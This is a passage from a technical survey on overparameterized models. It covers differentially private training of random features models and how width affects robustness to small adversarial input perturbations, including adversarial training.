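The analysis starts by letting the step size shrink to zero, so that the noisy steps become a stochastic differential equation with a drift, which is the non-random part of the motion, and continuous random noise. It then compares the resulting path with that of a second model that has the same noise but no clipping. For squared loss, the second model's drift is linear in its weights, so its path is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, whose distribution is known exactly. At each moment the weights are Gaussian, and their mean is where gradient descent without noise would be. The two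 paths are identical as long as no gradient in the second model is longer than the clipping threshold C.

To show that no gradient is clipped, the proof bounds the error on every training example throughout training. The error has a part from noise-free gradient descent and a part from the noise. The bound on the noise-free part uses the leave-one-out formula from the section on stability. Removing one example moves the final weights by a distance of order 1/√p, up to logarithms, so the error on that example stays close to the error of a model trained without it. The bound on the noise part comes from a comparison with noise that accumulates without the pull of the training data and therefore spreads out more. With high probability, both parts stay below a multiple of log n for all n examples, while clipping would start at about log²n.

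When clipping can be ignored, the final weights are a Gaussian vector centered at the early-stopped solution. The mean squared noise in the output is of order (d/(nε))², up to logarithms, and the mean squared change in the output from stopping early is of order d/n + n/d^(3/2). The theorem contains the square roots of these quantities because a small change e in the output can change the squared error by about 2e times the existing error.

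### The experiments

In their main test of the theorem, Bombari and Mondelli trained random features models with the tanh activation on 2,000 Gaussian inputs with d = 100, labelled by the sign of u·x for a fixed direction u. The privacy level was ε = 4 with δ = 1/n. The non-private model's test error had the usual peak at p = n, but the private model's test error fell steadily as p grew and levelled off close to the non-private error. Stopping early acts much like a ridge penalty, which also removes the peak.

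They then fixed C at 0.5√p and varied the number of steps. The best number of steps was smaller for larger p, as the theory predicts. When they plotted test error against t·p/d instead of the number of steps, the curves for different widths overlapped. An engineer can therefore search for good settings on a small model and rescale them for a large one.

The experiments at p = 40,000 covered a grid of clipping lengths C and numbers of steps. A large C with many steps gave too much noise. If C was much larger than √p, the algorithm scaled its noise to gradients longer than any that occurred. A small C with few steps left the model almost untrained. A small C with many steps worked well, although the proof does not cover this case because clipping then shortens most of the gradients.

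The last experiment used two-layer ReLU networks on MNIST, with both layers trained, n = 50,000 and ε = 1. Test accuracy rose until p reached about 100,000 and then stayed level up to about 10 million parameters. With the width fixed at 1,000, the gap between private and ordinary training narrowed as n grew. These networks are not random features models, so the theorem does not apply to them, but the result shows that extra width can be harmless in a small trained network.

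In all these comparisons, Bombari and Mondelli picked the settings with the best validation results. A hospital that tuned its settings on private records would have to include that search in its total privacy loss.

### How free is it?

The bound is not very informative at realistic sizes. Bombari and Mondelli name CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000 and d of about 3,000, as a data set in the right range. At ε = 1 and ignoring logarithmic factors, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.25 and 0.54. They add up to 0.85, while a model that always outputs zero has an error of 1 when the labels are 1 and −1. For ImageNet, using their figures of 1.3 million images and d = 90,000, the sum is about 0.55.

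Most of this comes from the two terms that do not contain ε. As n grows, √(d/n) falls and √(n/d^(3/2)) rises. Their sum is smallest at n = d^(5/4), where it is 2/d^(1/8). For this minimum to be 0.1, d would have to be about 26 billion.

The full theorem also multiplies the first term by log⁵n, which is nearly 150,000 for CIFAR-10. It requires n to be much larger than d·log²d and much smaller than d^(3/2)/log³d. For CIFAR-10 these limits are about 200,000 and 330, so no n can satisfy both. If we take the constants to be one, both conditions can hold only when d is above 10^15. These logarithmic factors are most likely a by-product of the proof, since the experiments already show the effect at d = 100. At practical sizes, the evidence for the effect therefore comes from the experiments, and the theorem helps explain it.

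The theorem also needs p to be at least of order n², or 2.5 billion for CIFAR-10. The step in the proof that controls all n examples at once creates this requirement. Bombari and Mondelli expect p much larger than n to be enough, and their experiments support this, because most of the models had p far below n². The activation must have μ0 = μ2 = 0, which holds for tanh but not for ReLU.

The non-private model used for comparison matters more. When n is between d and d^(3/2), that model is on its first plateau and gains almost nothing from more examples. The private model does benefit, because each individual example is easier to hide in a larger dataset. This is why privacy does not reduce performance in this setting.

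Private training would have a harder standard to meet if the model could use the extra examples. As n approaches d², the random features model starts to learn the quadratic part, and Bombari and Mondelli say it is unclear whether private training would improve at the same rate. They expect their result to hold on the later plateaus too. Networks that learn their features may also keep improving where random features do not. *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (2025) analyses a two-layer convolutional network of this kind and finds that private training needs a stronger signal relative to the noise in the data than ordinary training does.

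The theorem therefore shows that width does no harm, but not that it helps. On this plateau, the random features model learns a linear function of the inputs, which private linear regression on the d raw inputs could also learn.

### Adding the noise after training

In output perturbation, we train the model normally and add noise once to the finished weights, instead of at every training step. Liao, Needell and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Random Feature Model*, apply it to the minimum-norm interpolator, with sines and cosines of random projections as the features. To set the amount of noise, they need to bound how far the weights can move when one example changes. If p is sufficiently larger than n and the random projections vary fast enough, the feature vectors of different examples are almost orthogonal, so ΦΦᵀ is close to p times the identity. When the label vector has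 length at most 1, the interpolator's weight vector then has length at most about 1/√p. Changing one example can therefore move the weights by at most about 2/√p.

This distance shrinks as the model gets wider, so each weight needs less noise, and the noise in the output again does not depend on p. But the bound has no factor of d/n and does not improve with more data, because it adds up the lengths of the two weight vectors. A sharper bound would not change this much. By the leave-one-out formula, the weights of an interpolator with labels of ordinary size move by about 1/√p when we remove one example, however many others there are, because the model has to fit that example's label exactly. The noise needed to hide this would change the output by about 1/ε. The early-stopped model's weights move only about d/(n√p), which for CIFAR-10 is 16 times less. Early stopping is therefore essential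 to Bombari and Mondelli's result, and output perturbation cannot make an interpolator private with the same negligible loss of accuracy.

The guarantee of Liao and colleagues is also weaker than it looks, because their bound on how far the weights move holds with high probability for random data, whereas differential privacy has to hold for every data set. If two patients have nearly identical records but different diagnoses, the interpolator needs very large weights to fit both, and changing one diagnosis can move the weights much further than the bound allows. The noise would then be too small to protect these two patients.

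In the experiments, the test error of the private model fell as p grew. On a data set of medical costs with ε = 1, it fell from 0.39 with 2,000 features to 0.11 with 10,000. The model also had lower error than two earlier private methods for random features, whose error did not fall with p on synthetic data. However, these figures seem inconsistent with the formulas. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise formula gives the output a variance of at least several dozen, so the experiments presumably scaled the features differently. The noise formula also requires the length of the label vector to be below 1, which the labels in this test, each between 0 and 1, do not guarantee. The experiments therefore do not show how accurate the method is at the stated level of privacy.

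Liao and colleagues also claim that random features make private models fairer. Adding noise to a linear model raises each group's squared error in proportion to the average squared length of its input vectors. Sine and cosine feature vectors have the same length for everyone, so the noise raises every group's error by the same amount. This argument is sound, but it only concerns the error added by the noise. If the non-private model already predicts worse for one group, adding the same error to every group does not close the gap.

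They also measured how much the distribution of predictions differed between groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. Between smokers and non-smokers, the difference was 0.87 for actual medical costs, 0.41 for the private random features model's predictions, and 0.52 for those of a private linear model. They present the 0.41 as an advantage, but smokers in this data set have much higher costs, so a model that understates the difference is less accurate.

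### Exact calculations for linear regression

For plain linear regression, where p equals d, researchers have calculated the test error of private training almost exactly when d and n are both large, rather than only bounding it from above. *Differentially Private Learning Beyond the Classical Dimensionality Regime* (2024) does so for output perturbation and for methods that add noise to the loss. *High-Dimensional Private Linear Regression with Optimal Rates* (Bombari, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studies gradient descent that uses each example once, with a clipping length comparable to the length of a typical gradient or smaller, a case that the random features proof avoids.

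They show that the test error follows a set of d ordinary differential equations, which reduce to a single one when the inputs vary equally in all directions. In that equation, the descent lowers the error, while noise from using a single example at a time and noise from the privacy mechanism raise it. The privacy noise contributes in proportion to C², so halving C cuts its contribution to a quarter. The clipped gradients still point in the right direction, but the descent is slower. This explains why private training often works best with a small C.

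With a well-chosen C and a step size that decreases over time, the excess test error is of order

d/n + d²/(n²ρ²),

where ρ measures privacy in a slightly different way from ε, with smaller values again meaning stronger privacy. They also prove that no private algorithm can do better in general, apart from a constant factor. Privacy becomes the larger part of the cost only when ρ is below √(d/n), or about 0.25 at the sizes of CIFAR-10. Their second term has the same form as the mean squared output noise in the random features model, (d/(nε))². In linear regression d is also the number of parameters, but the random features theorem shows that, in its range, the cost depends on the input dimension.

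Lin, Kolaczyk and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares*, leave out clipping. They replace the training steps with a continuous random process and derive an exact curve for its test error. This error is that of noise-free gradient descent plus contributions from the random examples and the added noise. In simulations with d = 1,000 and n = 1,500, single training runs followed the curve closely.

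Lin and colleagues' results on privacy are less certain. They calculate the privacy loss of the continuous process and conjecture that its distribution matches that of real training. Bombari and colleagues point out that this is not a differential privacy guarantee for the algorithm itself. In the simulations, Lin and colleagues searched for the worst pair of examples only within the data they had generated. Without clipping, an example outside that range can have a much longer gradient and reveal much more about itself. They also found that training without clipping gave a lower test error than training with it, but they used the same amount of noise in both cases, whereas the main advantage of clipping is that it allows less noise for the same guarantee.

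## Do more parameters make a model robust to small input changes?

Private training protects the people whose records went into a model. It does nothing against someone who alters the inputs that the model receives afterwards, like the cat photograph that turns into a "dog" after an invisible change to every pixel. Most models get no special training against such changes, so it matters whether extra parameters alone make the output steadier. (The next section covers training on deliberately altered examples.)

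### Sensitivity

Suppose an attacker may move an input z by a distance of at most r. If r is small, the output changes most when the attacker moves along the gradient of f, and the change is about r·‖∇f(z)‖. How large r can be before people notice depends on the input. Changing every pixel by 2% of its typical size moves an image by 2% of its length ‖z‖, whether it has a thousand pixels or a million. The attacker's r is therefore a fixed fraction of ‖z‖, and the output changes by that fraction times the sensitivity,

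Sens(z) = ‖z‖·‖∇f(z)‖.

The labels are 1 and −1 however many pixels an image has, so a robust model's sensitivity must not grow with the number of pixels d. If it grew like √d, it would be about 32 for a thousand pixels and 1,000 for a million, and a 2% attack would move the output by about 0.6 and 20 respectively. Random noise of the same length would move the output for the million-pixel image by only about 0.02, because a random direction in d dimensions has only about 1/√d of its length along the gradient.

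Bombari and colleagues measure sensitivity at a typical test input. Other authors use the Lipschitz constant, which is stricter because it is the largest gradient norm at any input. They often rescale the inputs to length 1, which makes the gradient norm equal to the sensitivity.

### The universal law of robustness

In 2021 Bubeck and Sellke proved a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of almost any kind of model that fits noisy labels more closely than the noise level. If the model has p parameters and is trained on n inputs of length 1 in d dimensions, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order √(nd/p), up to logarithmic factors. For CIFAR-10, where n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, √(nd/p) is about 55 at p = n and falls to 1 only at p = nd, or about 154 million. Fitting the labels smoothly therefore takes about d times as many parameters as the roughly n needed just to fit them.

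The reason is a counting argument. The theorem assumes isoperimetry, a property of Gaussian inputs and of inputs spread evenly over a sphere. Under this assumption, a function with Lipschitz constant L varies by only about L/√d between random inputs of length 1. Because the outputs vary so little, the probability that a function chosen before seeing the data has outputs that rise and fall with n independent noise terms is only about e^(−nd/L²), leaving out constants in the exponent. A model class with p parameters contains roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so we can expect one of them to fit the noise only if p is at least about nd/L². Solving for L gives the bound.

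Under these assumptions, the argument shows that a smooth, robust fit requires p ≥ dn. It does not show that a particular architecture contains such a fit once p exceeds dn, or that training would find it. Random features models also have a privacy problem at this width, since Iurada and colleagues found that attackers can rebuild the training inputs once the model has about dn parameters.

The assumption about the data matters too. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops it and concludes that p of order n may then be enough for a smooth fit. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reviews such results and gives a lower bound of order n^(1/d) on the Lipschitz constant for general inputs in a bounded region. We would expect such a bound because two nearby inputs can have different labels. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is only 1.004, which is no obstacle to a smooth fit.

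### Random features models stay sensitive at every width

Dohmatob (2021), in *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness*, studied the same conflict for two-layer models with fixed features. Here "memorization" means fitting the labels more closely than the noise variance. For inputs of length 1 and p proportional to d, the root-mean-square gradient norm of a random features model is at least of order

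(noise variance − training error)·√n,

up to logarithmic factors. This holds for every model whose weights are a combination of the training feature vectors, including ridge regression. A ridge penalty that raises the training error to the noise level therefore removes the obstacle. Dohmatob also proved that the bound is tight, because the minimum-norm interpolator with the ReLU reaches it.

When p is proportional to d, the universal law also gives a bound of order √n, so the result adds little at these widths. For infinitely wide models, the universal law's bound is zero, but Dohmatob proved the same √n bound for such models with n below d, so infinite width did not make them smooth.

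Bombari and colleagues proved that the same is true at finite widths far above dn. If p is much larger than n and d, up to logarithmic factors, the sensitivity of the minimum-norm interpolator at a new input is at least of order n^(1/6), with very high probability. The theorem has three main conditions:

- The labels contain independent noise.
- n is much smaller than d^(3/2).
- The derivative of the activation has a nonzero average under a standard Gaussian. Integration by parts shows that this average is the linear Hermite coefficient μ1, so the activation must have a linear part.

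The activation must also be smooth, which excludes the ReLU itself but allows smoothed versions of it.

Self-induced regularization helps explain the result. A very wide random features model behaves like ridge regression on the raw inputs with a fixed penalty, so its gradient with respect to the input is close to that regression's coefficient vector. Once the model is wide enough for this description to hold, widening it further barely changes the gradient.

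### The proof in three steps

The gradient of the minimum-norm interpolator is linear in the labels, so we can write it as ∇f(z) = M(z)·y, where M(z) is a d × n matrix.

The label vector y is the sum of the true values and a noise vector whose independent entries have standard deviation τ. Multiplying this noise by the matrix M(z) gives a vector of length about τ‖M(z)‖_F, where the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The true values are independent of the noise, so they cannot systematically cancel it. Bombari and colleagues conclude that, with high probability, the sensitivity is at least (τ/2)·‖z‖·‖M(z)‖_F, which depends on the labels only through τ.

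The matrix M(z) is the product of the inverse of the feature kernel ΦΦᵀ, which depends only on the training data, and a matrix that contains the test input. Bombari and colleagues call the second matrix the interaction matrix. It measures how the derivatives of the features at z overlap with the features of each training example. Dividing its norm by the largest eigenvalue of the kernel gives a lower bound on ‖M(z)‖_F. This requires first subtracting the average feature vector from every row of Φ, because the average would otherwise create one very large eigenvalue and make the bound useless. Much of the technical work goes into this subtraction. When n is larger than d, the largest remaining eigenvalue is of order np/d.

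**The interaction matrix.** The column for training example xᵢ is a sum over the p neurons. A neuron with weight vector v contributes φ′(v·z)·φ(v·xᵢ)·v, with the average of φ subtracted. The factor φ′(v·z) averages to μ1. The linear part of φ(v·xᵢ) is μ1·v·xᵢ, and the average of (v·xᵢ)·v is xᵢ/d. The column is therefore close to μ1²·p·xᵢ/d. Each training example tilts the model along its own input, and the tilt comes from the linear part of the activation. A column has length μ1²·p/√d, so the whole matrix has norm

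μ1²·p·√(n/d).

Putting the pieces together for n larger than d, and leaving out constants, gives

Sens(z) ≥ τ · √d · (d/(np)) · p·√(n/d) = τ·d/√n.

The width p cancels because widening the model increases the interaction matrix and the kernel by the same factor. The proof has an error term of order √(n/d), which is smaller than d/√n only when n is well below d^(3/2). In that range d/√n is larger than n^(1/6), which gives the form of the theorem. For n below d, the kernel's largest eigenvalue is of order p, and the same calculation gives √n, which agrees with Dohmatob's result.

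The table compares these bounds for d = 1,000, with constants and logarithms set to one and noise of standard deviation 1.

| n | Universal law at p = 100 million | Random features, from the noise | n^(1/6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 10 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 32 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 30,000 | 0.5 | 5.8 | 5.6 |

The universal law alone would allow a model of this width to be very smooth, but the random features model is not. The n^(1/6) figure is pessimistic except near n = d^(3/2), where it is accurate.

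With n = 50,000, as for CIFAR-10, n^(1/6) is about 6. The sharper expression d/√n gives about 14. A 2% attack would then move the output by 0.1 to 0.3, which is noticeable but would not flip a confident prediction. The unknown constants could change these figures considerably. The bound is also proportional to the label noise, so a tenth of the noise gives a tenth of the bound. It grows very slowly with n, since doubling n^(1/6) takes 64 times as many examples. The theorem shows that the sensitivity eventually grows without limit, but it gives no reliable estimate for a data set of ordinary size.

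### The activation matters more than the type of model

For neural tangent kernel regression, Bombari and colleagues proved a result in the opposite direction. They used a two-layer network with 2k neurons, so that p = 2kd, and an even activation, meaning one with φ(−z) = φ(z), such as z². The two halves of the network start with identical weights and opposite signs in the last layer, so the output starts at zero. If n is at most of order k, and k is at most of order d, the sensitivity after training is at most of order

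√(nd/p),

times log k. This matches the universal law's lower bound up to logarithmic factors, and it also confirms, for a slightly different measure of sensitivity, an earlier conjecture that two-layer networks can be this smooth.

The two theorems contrast a robust NTK model with a random features model that is not robust, but they also differ in their activations, and the experiments suggest that the activation matters more. Bombari and colleagues trained both kinds of model with both tanh and z² on Gaussian data, with d = 1,000 and n = 400, 800 and 1,600, and averaged the results over ten runs.

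| Model | Activation | Linear part μ1 | Sensitivity as p grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | tanh | nonzero | levels off at a high value |
| Random features | z² | zero | much lower, still falling at the largest p |
| NTK | tanh | nonzero | levels off, about ten times higher than with z² |
| NTK | z² | zero | still falling at the largest p |

Each model was sensitive to small input changes with a tanh activation and much less so with z². The gap between the activations also appeared in tests on two classes each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the theory, an activation without a linear part makes the interaction matrix much smaller, so the examples no longer make the model's output slope in the direction of their inputs.

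The curves for z² probably level off as well. A rough calculation for very wide random features models with this activation gives a sensitivity of about 2√(n/d) for labels of size 1, whatever the width. At d = 1,000 this is 1.3 for n = 400 and 2.5 for n = 1,600, so it stays small only if n is not much larger than d. The NTK theorem's bound similarly becomes small only if n is much smaller than d, because n has to be much smaller than k, and k cannot be much larger than d.

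### A smooth model may predict very little

If a model's sensitivity stays bounded as the input dimension d grows, its predictions on new Gaussian inputs must become nearly constant. Neither theorem includes this result. It follows from the Poincaré inequality, which says that the variance of a smooth function of Gaussian inputs is at most the average of its squared gradient norm. Dohmatob's proofs use the version for the sphere. Since Gaussian inputs have length about √d, a model's root-mean-square sensitivity is at least about √d times the standard deviation of its predictions. If d is 1,000 and the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.5, the sensitivity is at least about 16.

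So on Gaussian data, a model with bounded sensitivity gives nearly the same output for almost every new input. It can still fit the training labels by changing its output near the training points, but its squared test error is about the same as that of a constant prediction. Even a model that learns the correct function can fail the robustness test. For example, the linear function u·x, with u of length 1, has a sensitivity of √d, which grows with the input dimension d.

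Even activations have the same drawback. With φ(z) = z², both the random features model and the NTK model satisfy f(−x) = f(x), so neither can learn a rule that assigns one class to each side of a plane. Their low sensitivity comes partly from being unable to represent more sensitive functions like this one.

Models of real images may be able to be both accurate and robust, because the images need not satisfy isoperimetry as a whole. Suppose the inputs have length about √d and form two clusters, one for each class, whose centres are √d apart. A function can rise from −1 at one centre to 1 at the other with a gradient norm of about 2/√d. Its sensitivity is then only about 2, so it is both accurate and robust. Experiments on real data, where the classes form such clusters to varying degrees, are needed to test whether a trained model learns such a function.

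### Tests on image classifiers

In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) attacked kernel methods, random features classifiers and neural networks on several image data sets. Their main measure was robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still classifies correctly when the attacker may change every pixel by up to a set amount. Two of the attacks follow the gradient of the loss to increase it. A third, SPSA, estimates the gradient using only the classifier's outputs on randomly changed inputs.

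For classifiers using random features that approximate the Gaussian kernel, robust accuracy was low with few features and rose steadily as the number of features grew. This held for both squared loss and cross-entropy loss (the standard loss for classification), and under both kinds of attack. With enough features, these classifiers were often more robust than fully connected networks and LeNet, a small convolutional network.

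The gradient attacks made the Laplace kernel classifiers look robust, but SPSA reduced their accuracy substantially. This is gradient masking, in which the gradients are a poor guide for finding successful attacks. Yadav and colleagues attribute it to the random projections, which come from a heavy-tailed distribution and include some extremely large values. These make the outputs oscillate rapidly, so a small step along the gradient reveals little about where the loss is high. With the squared loss, the robustness of these classifiers varied erratically with the number of features.

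At first sight the Gaussian results contradict Bombari and colleagues. Several differences make the conflict smaller than it looks:

- **Width.** The ten-class experiments used 10,000 to 60,000 features, while these data sets have 60,000 training images. The number of features was therefore at most about n, and the theorem applies only when it is much larger than n. In the experiments on Gaussian data, too, sensitivity was falling or level as p grew, so an improvement with width is compatible with a high plateau later.
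- **Noise and regularization.** The theorem concerns exact fits of noisy labels. Yadav and colleagues tuned a ridge penalty for accuracy on unaltered images, and labels for clothes or digits contain little noise.
- **What counts as failure.** A classifier fails only when another class gets the highest score. If its scores on correct answers become more decisive with width, it can withstand more attacks even though its sensitivity stays the same.
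- **Attack strength.** Robust accuracy depends on the size of the allowed change. A sensitivity that stays at 6 lets small attacks fail and large ones succeed. The theorem is about what happens as n grows, and the experiments vary only p.

The experiments therefore give good evidence that at ordinary sizes a wider random features classifier is often more robust, at least with the Gaussian kernel. They do not test the theorem's claim about very wide models that fit noise. Yadav and colleagues criticize a different result, by Hassani and Javanmard, and suggest it is too pessimistic because it assumes features without preferred directions. But Hassani and Javanmard study models trained against attacks, whereas the classifiers in these experiments had ordinary training.

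In the same tests, kernel methods, the infinite-width limit, were consistently more robust than networks with ordinary training, by up to 40 percentage points on ten-class tasks. The loss made a large difference. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, with changes of up to 40/255 of the pixel range, the Gaussian kernel kept 73.4% accuracy with the logistic loss and only 12.5% with the squared loss. The logistic version had lower accuracy on unaltered images than almost all the other models. It may be more robust because it fits the training labels less closely, but the two versions were also tuned differently. A larger ridge penalty improved robustness only at very large values, which also reduced accuracy on unaltered images.

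Yadav and colleagues caution that their attacks were developed for neural networks and may overstate the robustness of kernel methods. Most of their data sets are also simple. On CIFAR-10, where they ran only a few experiments, the advantage over fully connected networks was at most 4 percentage points in the two-class tasks.

### A law for classifiers

The Lipschitz constant is a poor measure for a classifier, because multiplying all its scores by ten changes the constant and leaves every decision the same. The distance from an input to the nearest input with a different decision has no such problem. Working with the average of this distance, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, proved a version of the universal law for classifiers. (They call the average "class stability", which has nothing to do with removing a training example.) For inputs of about length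 1, a classifier that fits the training labels better than the best possible test error allows has an average distance of at most order

√(p/(nd)),

for p of at least n. At p = n this is 1/√d, or about 2% of the input's length for CIFAR-10. An average distance comparable to the length of the input again requires p of order dn. The proof covers finite sets of classifiers, with p standing for the logarithm of their number, and a second version covers networks with continuously varying weights. Isoperimetry is again an assumption, although von Berg and colleagues note that the argument extends to mixtures of several such distributions, like the two clusters above.

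They also trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with widths from 128 to 2,048, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They aimed for at least 99% training accuracy and left out the eight-layer fully connected network of width 128 on CIFAR-10, which did not reach it. To estimate how far each input was from a change in the network's decision, they attacked it with growing perturbations until the decision changed. The average distance rose with width, roughly in step with test accuracy, and began to level off. The largest fully connected network for CIFAR-10 had about 36 million parameters, less than a quarter of dn, so the improvement started well below the theorem's threshold. The attacks may have missed smaller perturbations that would have changed the decision, so these distances are probably too large. That would distort the trend only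 if the attacks became weaker on wider networks.

More parameters do not always make a network more robust. Yadav and colleagues found that WideResNet-28-10 lost accuracy faster than LeNet, a far smaller convolutional network, as the attacks grew stronger, although it was more accurate on unaltered images. The two networks differ in much more than size, so the comparison mainly shows that size alone does not determine robustness.

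### When exact fitting itself does the damage

All the lower bounds above assume that the model fits noise. Two papers from 2026 study how fitting noise affects robustness in a different setting, where d stays fixed and n grows, so the training inputs eventually fill the space. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, consider every method that fits all training labels to within a small tolerance, whatever its architecture. They measure the adversarial risk, which is the average squared error after the attacker moves each test input by up to r.

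If a training input lies within r of the test input, the attacker moves the test input there. A model that fits the training data exactly then outputs the noisy label, so its error includes the full noise. When n·r^d is small, the chance of finding a training input that close is about n·r^d, up to a constant, so exact fitting adds about that much to the adversarial risk. When n·r^d is large, the attacker can choose the training input with the worst noise from many nearby. The risk then grows like log(n·r^d) and eventually exceeds the risk of always predicting zero.

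This leads to what Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. With r fixed, more data make an interpolating model less robust, because every noisy label adds a spike to the function. The random features bound n^(1/6) also rises with n, but there the damage comes from a tilt of the whole function. Any model that fits the labels closely has the spikes, whatever its architecture. But a model that misses each label by a constant multiple of √(log n) can be as robust as the best method with no constraint on how closely it fits the labels.

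In one simulation, with a single input variable between −2 and 2 and 80 examples, two methods had similar ordinary test errors but very different errors under attack. Without an attack, the median error was 0.072 for an ordinary smoothing method and 0.093 for a method built to interpolate with little loss of accuracy. When the attacker could move each input by 0.05, the errors rose to 0.158 and 0.827, respectively.

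This mechanism becomes negligible in high dimension. For d = 3,072 and r = 0.1, with each coordinate between 0 and 1, r^d is 10^(−3,072), so no test image has a training image within r of it. At that size, the tilt found by Bombari and colleagues is the more plausible threat to robustness.

*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) proves a similar result for infinitely wide ReLU networks in the NTK regime. As n·r^d goes to infinity, the adversarial risk of the minimum-norm interpolator grows at least like log(n·r^d). This is compatible with the robust NTK model of Bombari and colleagues, which has an even activation and far fewer examples than input dimensions, so a new input has no training input nearby.

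Stopping early avoids the damage. Hou and colleagues proved that the same infinitely wide network, if training ends at a suitable time, reaches the best possible rate for the adversarial risk,

n^(−2s/(2s+d)) + r^(2·min(1, s)),

where s measures the smoothness of the true function and must exceed d/2. The first term is the usual cost of learning from n examples. The second comes from the attacker, and it remains even when the model knows the true function exactly, because the function itself changes when the input moves.

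In their experiments, the adversarial risk first fell and then rose as training continued, both on synthetic data with one and five input variables and on a data set of diabetes patients with ten. The rise was steep with one variable, while on the other two data sets the risk levelled off above its minimum. They also tried to repair the fully trained model by averaging its outputs over noisy copies of each input, after discarding the most extreme outputs. This kept the risk stable with one variable but worked poorly on the other two data sets.

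## Does adversarial training make larger models more robust?

Early stopping changes how long a model trains on its examples. Adversarial training changes the examples. At each step, the algorithm moves every training input to the nearby point where the current model's error is largest, keeps the label, and fits the model to the moved inputs. For a random features model with squared loss, the training problem is

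min over θ of (1/2n) Σᵢ max over ‖Δᵢ‖ ≤ r of (yᵢ − φ(V(xᵢ + Δᵢ))·θ)².

The inner maximum represents an attacker who can move each input by at most r. The outer minimum gives the weights with the lowest loss under this attack. The measure of success is again the adversarial risk, with an attacker of the same strength at test time.

Hassani and Javanmard calculated this risk exactly in the proportional limit. Their inputs are standard Gaussian, and each label is β·x plus noise of variance τ², where β has length 1. The activation is the ReLU minus 0.399, so that the features average to zero.

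### A formula for the worst perturbation

For a linear model w·x, the attacker's best move is easy to find. Moving x by Δ changes the output by w·Δ, which is at most r‖w‖, when Δ points along w. The attacker chooses the sign that makes the error larger, so the worst squared error is

(|y − w·x| + r‖w‖)².

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, built their analysis of linear models on this formula.

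A ReLU model is also linear in x as long as no neuron switches on or off. For example, in the toy model from the first section, with weights (2, −1, 1), the three neurons receive 1, −0.5 and 0.5 at the input (1, −0.5). Only the first and third are active, so the gradient of the output is 2·(1, 0) + 1·(1, 1) = (3, 1), with length 3.16. An attacker with r = 0.2 cannot switch any neuron on or off, so the output changes by at most 0.2 × 3.16 ≈ 0.63.

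In high dimension the attacker switches some neurons, but the attack changes the input to a typical neuron by only about r/√d. Hassani and Javanmard proved that ignoring the switches causes an error of order at most log(d)/d^(1/6). This bound shrinks slowly and is still about 2 at d = 100, so only their simulations support the formula at that size. They also proved that the gradient has almost the same length g at nearly all training inputs. The training loss therefore becomes the average of (|yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| + r·g)², up to a factor of one half.

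### From random features to a few equations

The second step is Gaussian equivalence, which replaces the nonlinear part of the features with independent noise. Hassani and Javanmard extended Hu and Lu's proof to the ReLU and to a loss with the extra term r·g. They compute g from the original features, because noise that does not depend on x would have no gradient in x. For the ReLU, g² is about the squared length of the model's linear part plus a quarter of ‖θ‖². The second term arises because different inputs activate different neurons.

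After the replacement, the error on a test input is a Gaussian variable whose variance M² is the ordinary test error, including label noise. Averaging (|error| + r·g)² gives

adversarial risk = M² + 2√(2/π)·r·g·M + r²·g².

With M = 1, g = 1 and r = 0.5, the risk is 1 + 0.80 + 0.25 = 2.05, about twice the ordinary error.

The third step applies the convex Gaussian min-max theorem to find M and g for the trained model. The theorem reduces training to a max-min problem over five numbers, which a computer solves quickly. The result depends only on p/d, n/d, τ² and r.

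### What happens as the model grows

Hassani and Javanmard found that the formula closely matched models trained by gradient descent with d = 100, n = 300 and noise variance 0.5. When r is near zero, the risk follows the usual double descent curve, with its peak at p = n and its lowest value at infinite width.

For larger r, the widest model is no longer the best. Without label noise and with r up to 0.5, the risk is lowest at some finite p above n and rises as p increases further. The same happens with label noise of variance 0.5 and r up to 0.05. In one of the plots for this noise level, the risk is lowest at a p below n.

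When r is at least 1, the risk rises with width to a peak at some p larger than n, then falls. It never falls below 1 + τ², the risk of a model that always outputs zero. The peak moves to wider models as r grows, probably because a model needs more features to fit the labels with a gentle slope than to fit them at all.

More data does not remove the problem. With r = 0.1 and n equal to 100d or 1,000d, the risk rose with p/n over the whole range of one plot. The risk has to fall at first, since a model with no features has risk 1 + τ², but it does so at widths of order d, a tiny fraction of n here.

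### How strong is the attack?

The risk formula also shows how well any model could do. Javanmard and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, the linear predictor with the lowest adversarial risk is the true function multiplied by a number below 1. A random features model cannot do better in the proportional limit, because its nonlinear part only increases M and g. For noise variance 0.5 the formula gives:

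| r | Risk of the true function | Lowest possible risk | Share of the true slope kept | Ordinary test error of the best predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 94% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 1.14 | 64% | 0.63 |
| 1 | 2.63 | 1.499 | 3% | 1.44 |
| 2 | 6.76 | 1.5 | 0% | 1.5 |

The model that always outputs zero has a risk of 1.5 in every row. At r = 1, no model of any width can beat it by more than about 0.001, and the trained models do worse than it because they overfit their 300 examples. Since there is so little room for improvement at r = 1, the results for smaller r are more informative about the effect of width. Without noise, the true function is the best predictor up to r ≈ 0.8, and zero is the best from r ≈ 1.25.

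The table also shows that, even with unlimited data, a predictor cannot lower its adversarial risk without raising its ordinary error.

Inputs have length about √d, so a perturbation of size r = 1 is 10% of the input's length at d = 100 and 1.8% at the dimension of CIFAR-10. In the theorem, r stays fixed as d grows, so the perturbation shrinks to zero relative to the input. If r instead grew in proportion to √d, a constant prediction would soon be the best one on Gaussian inputs.

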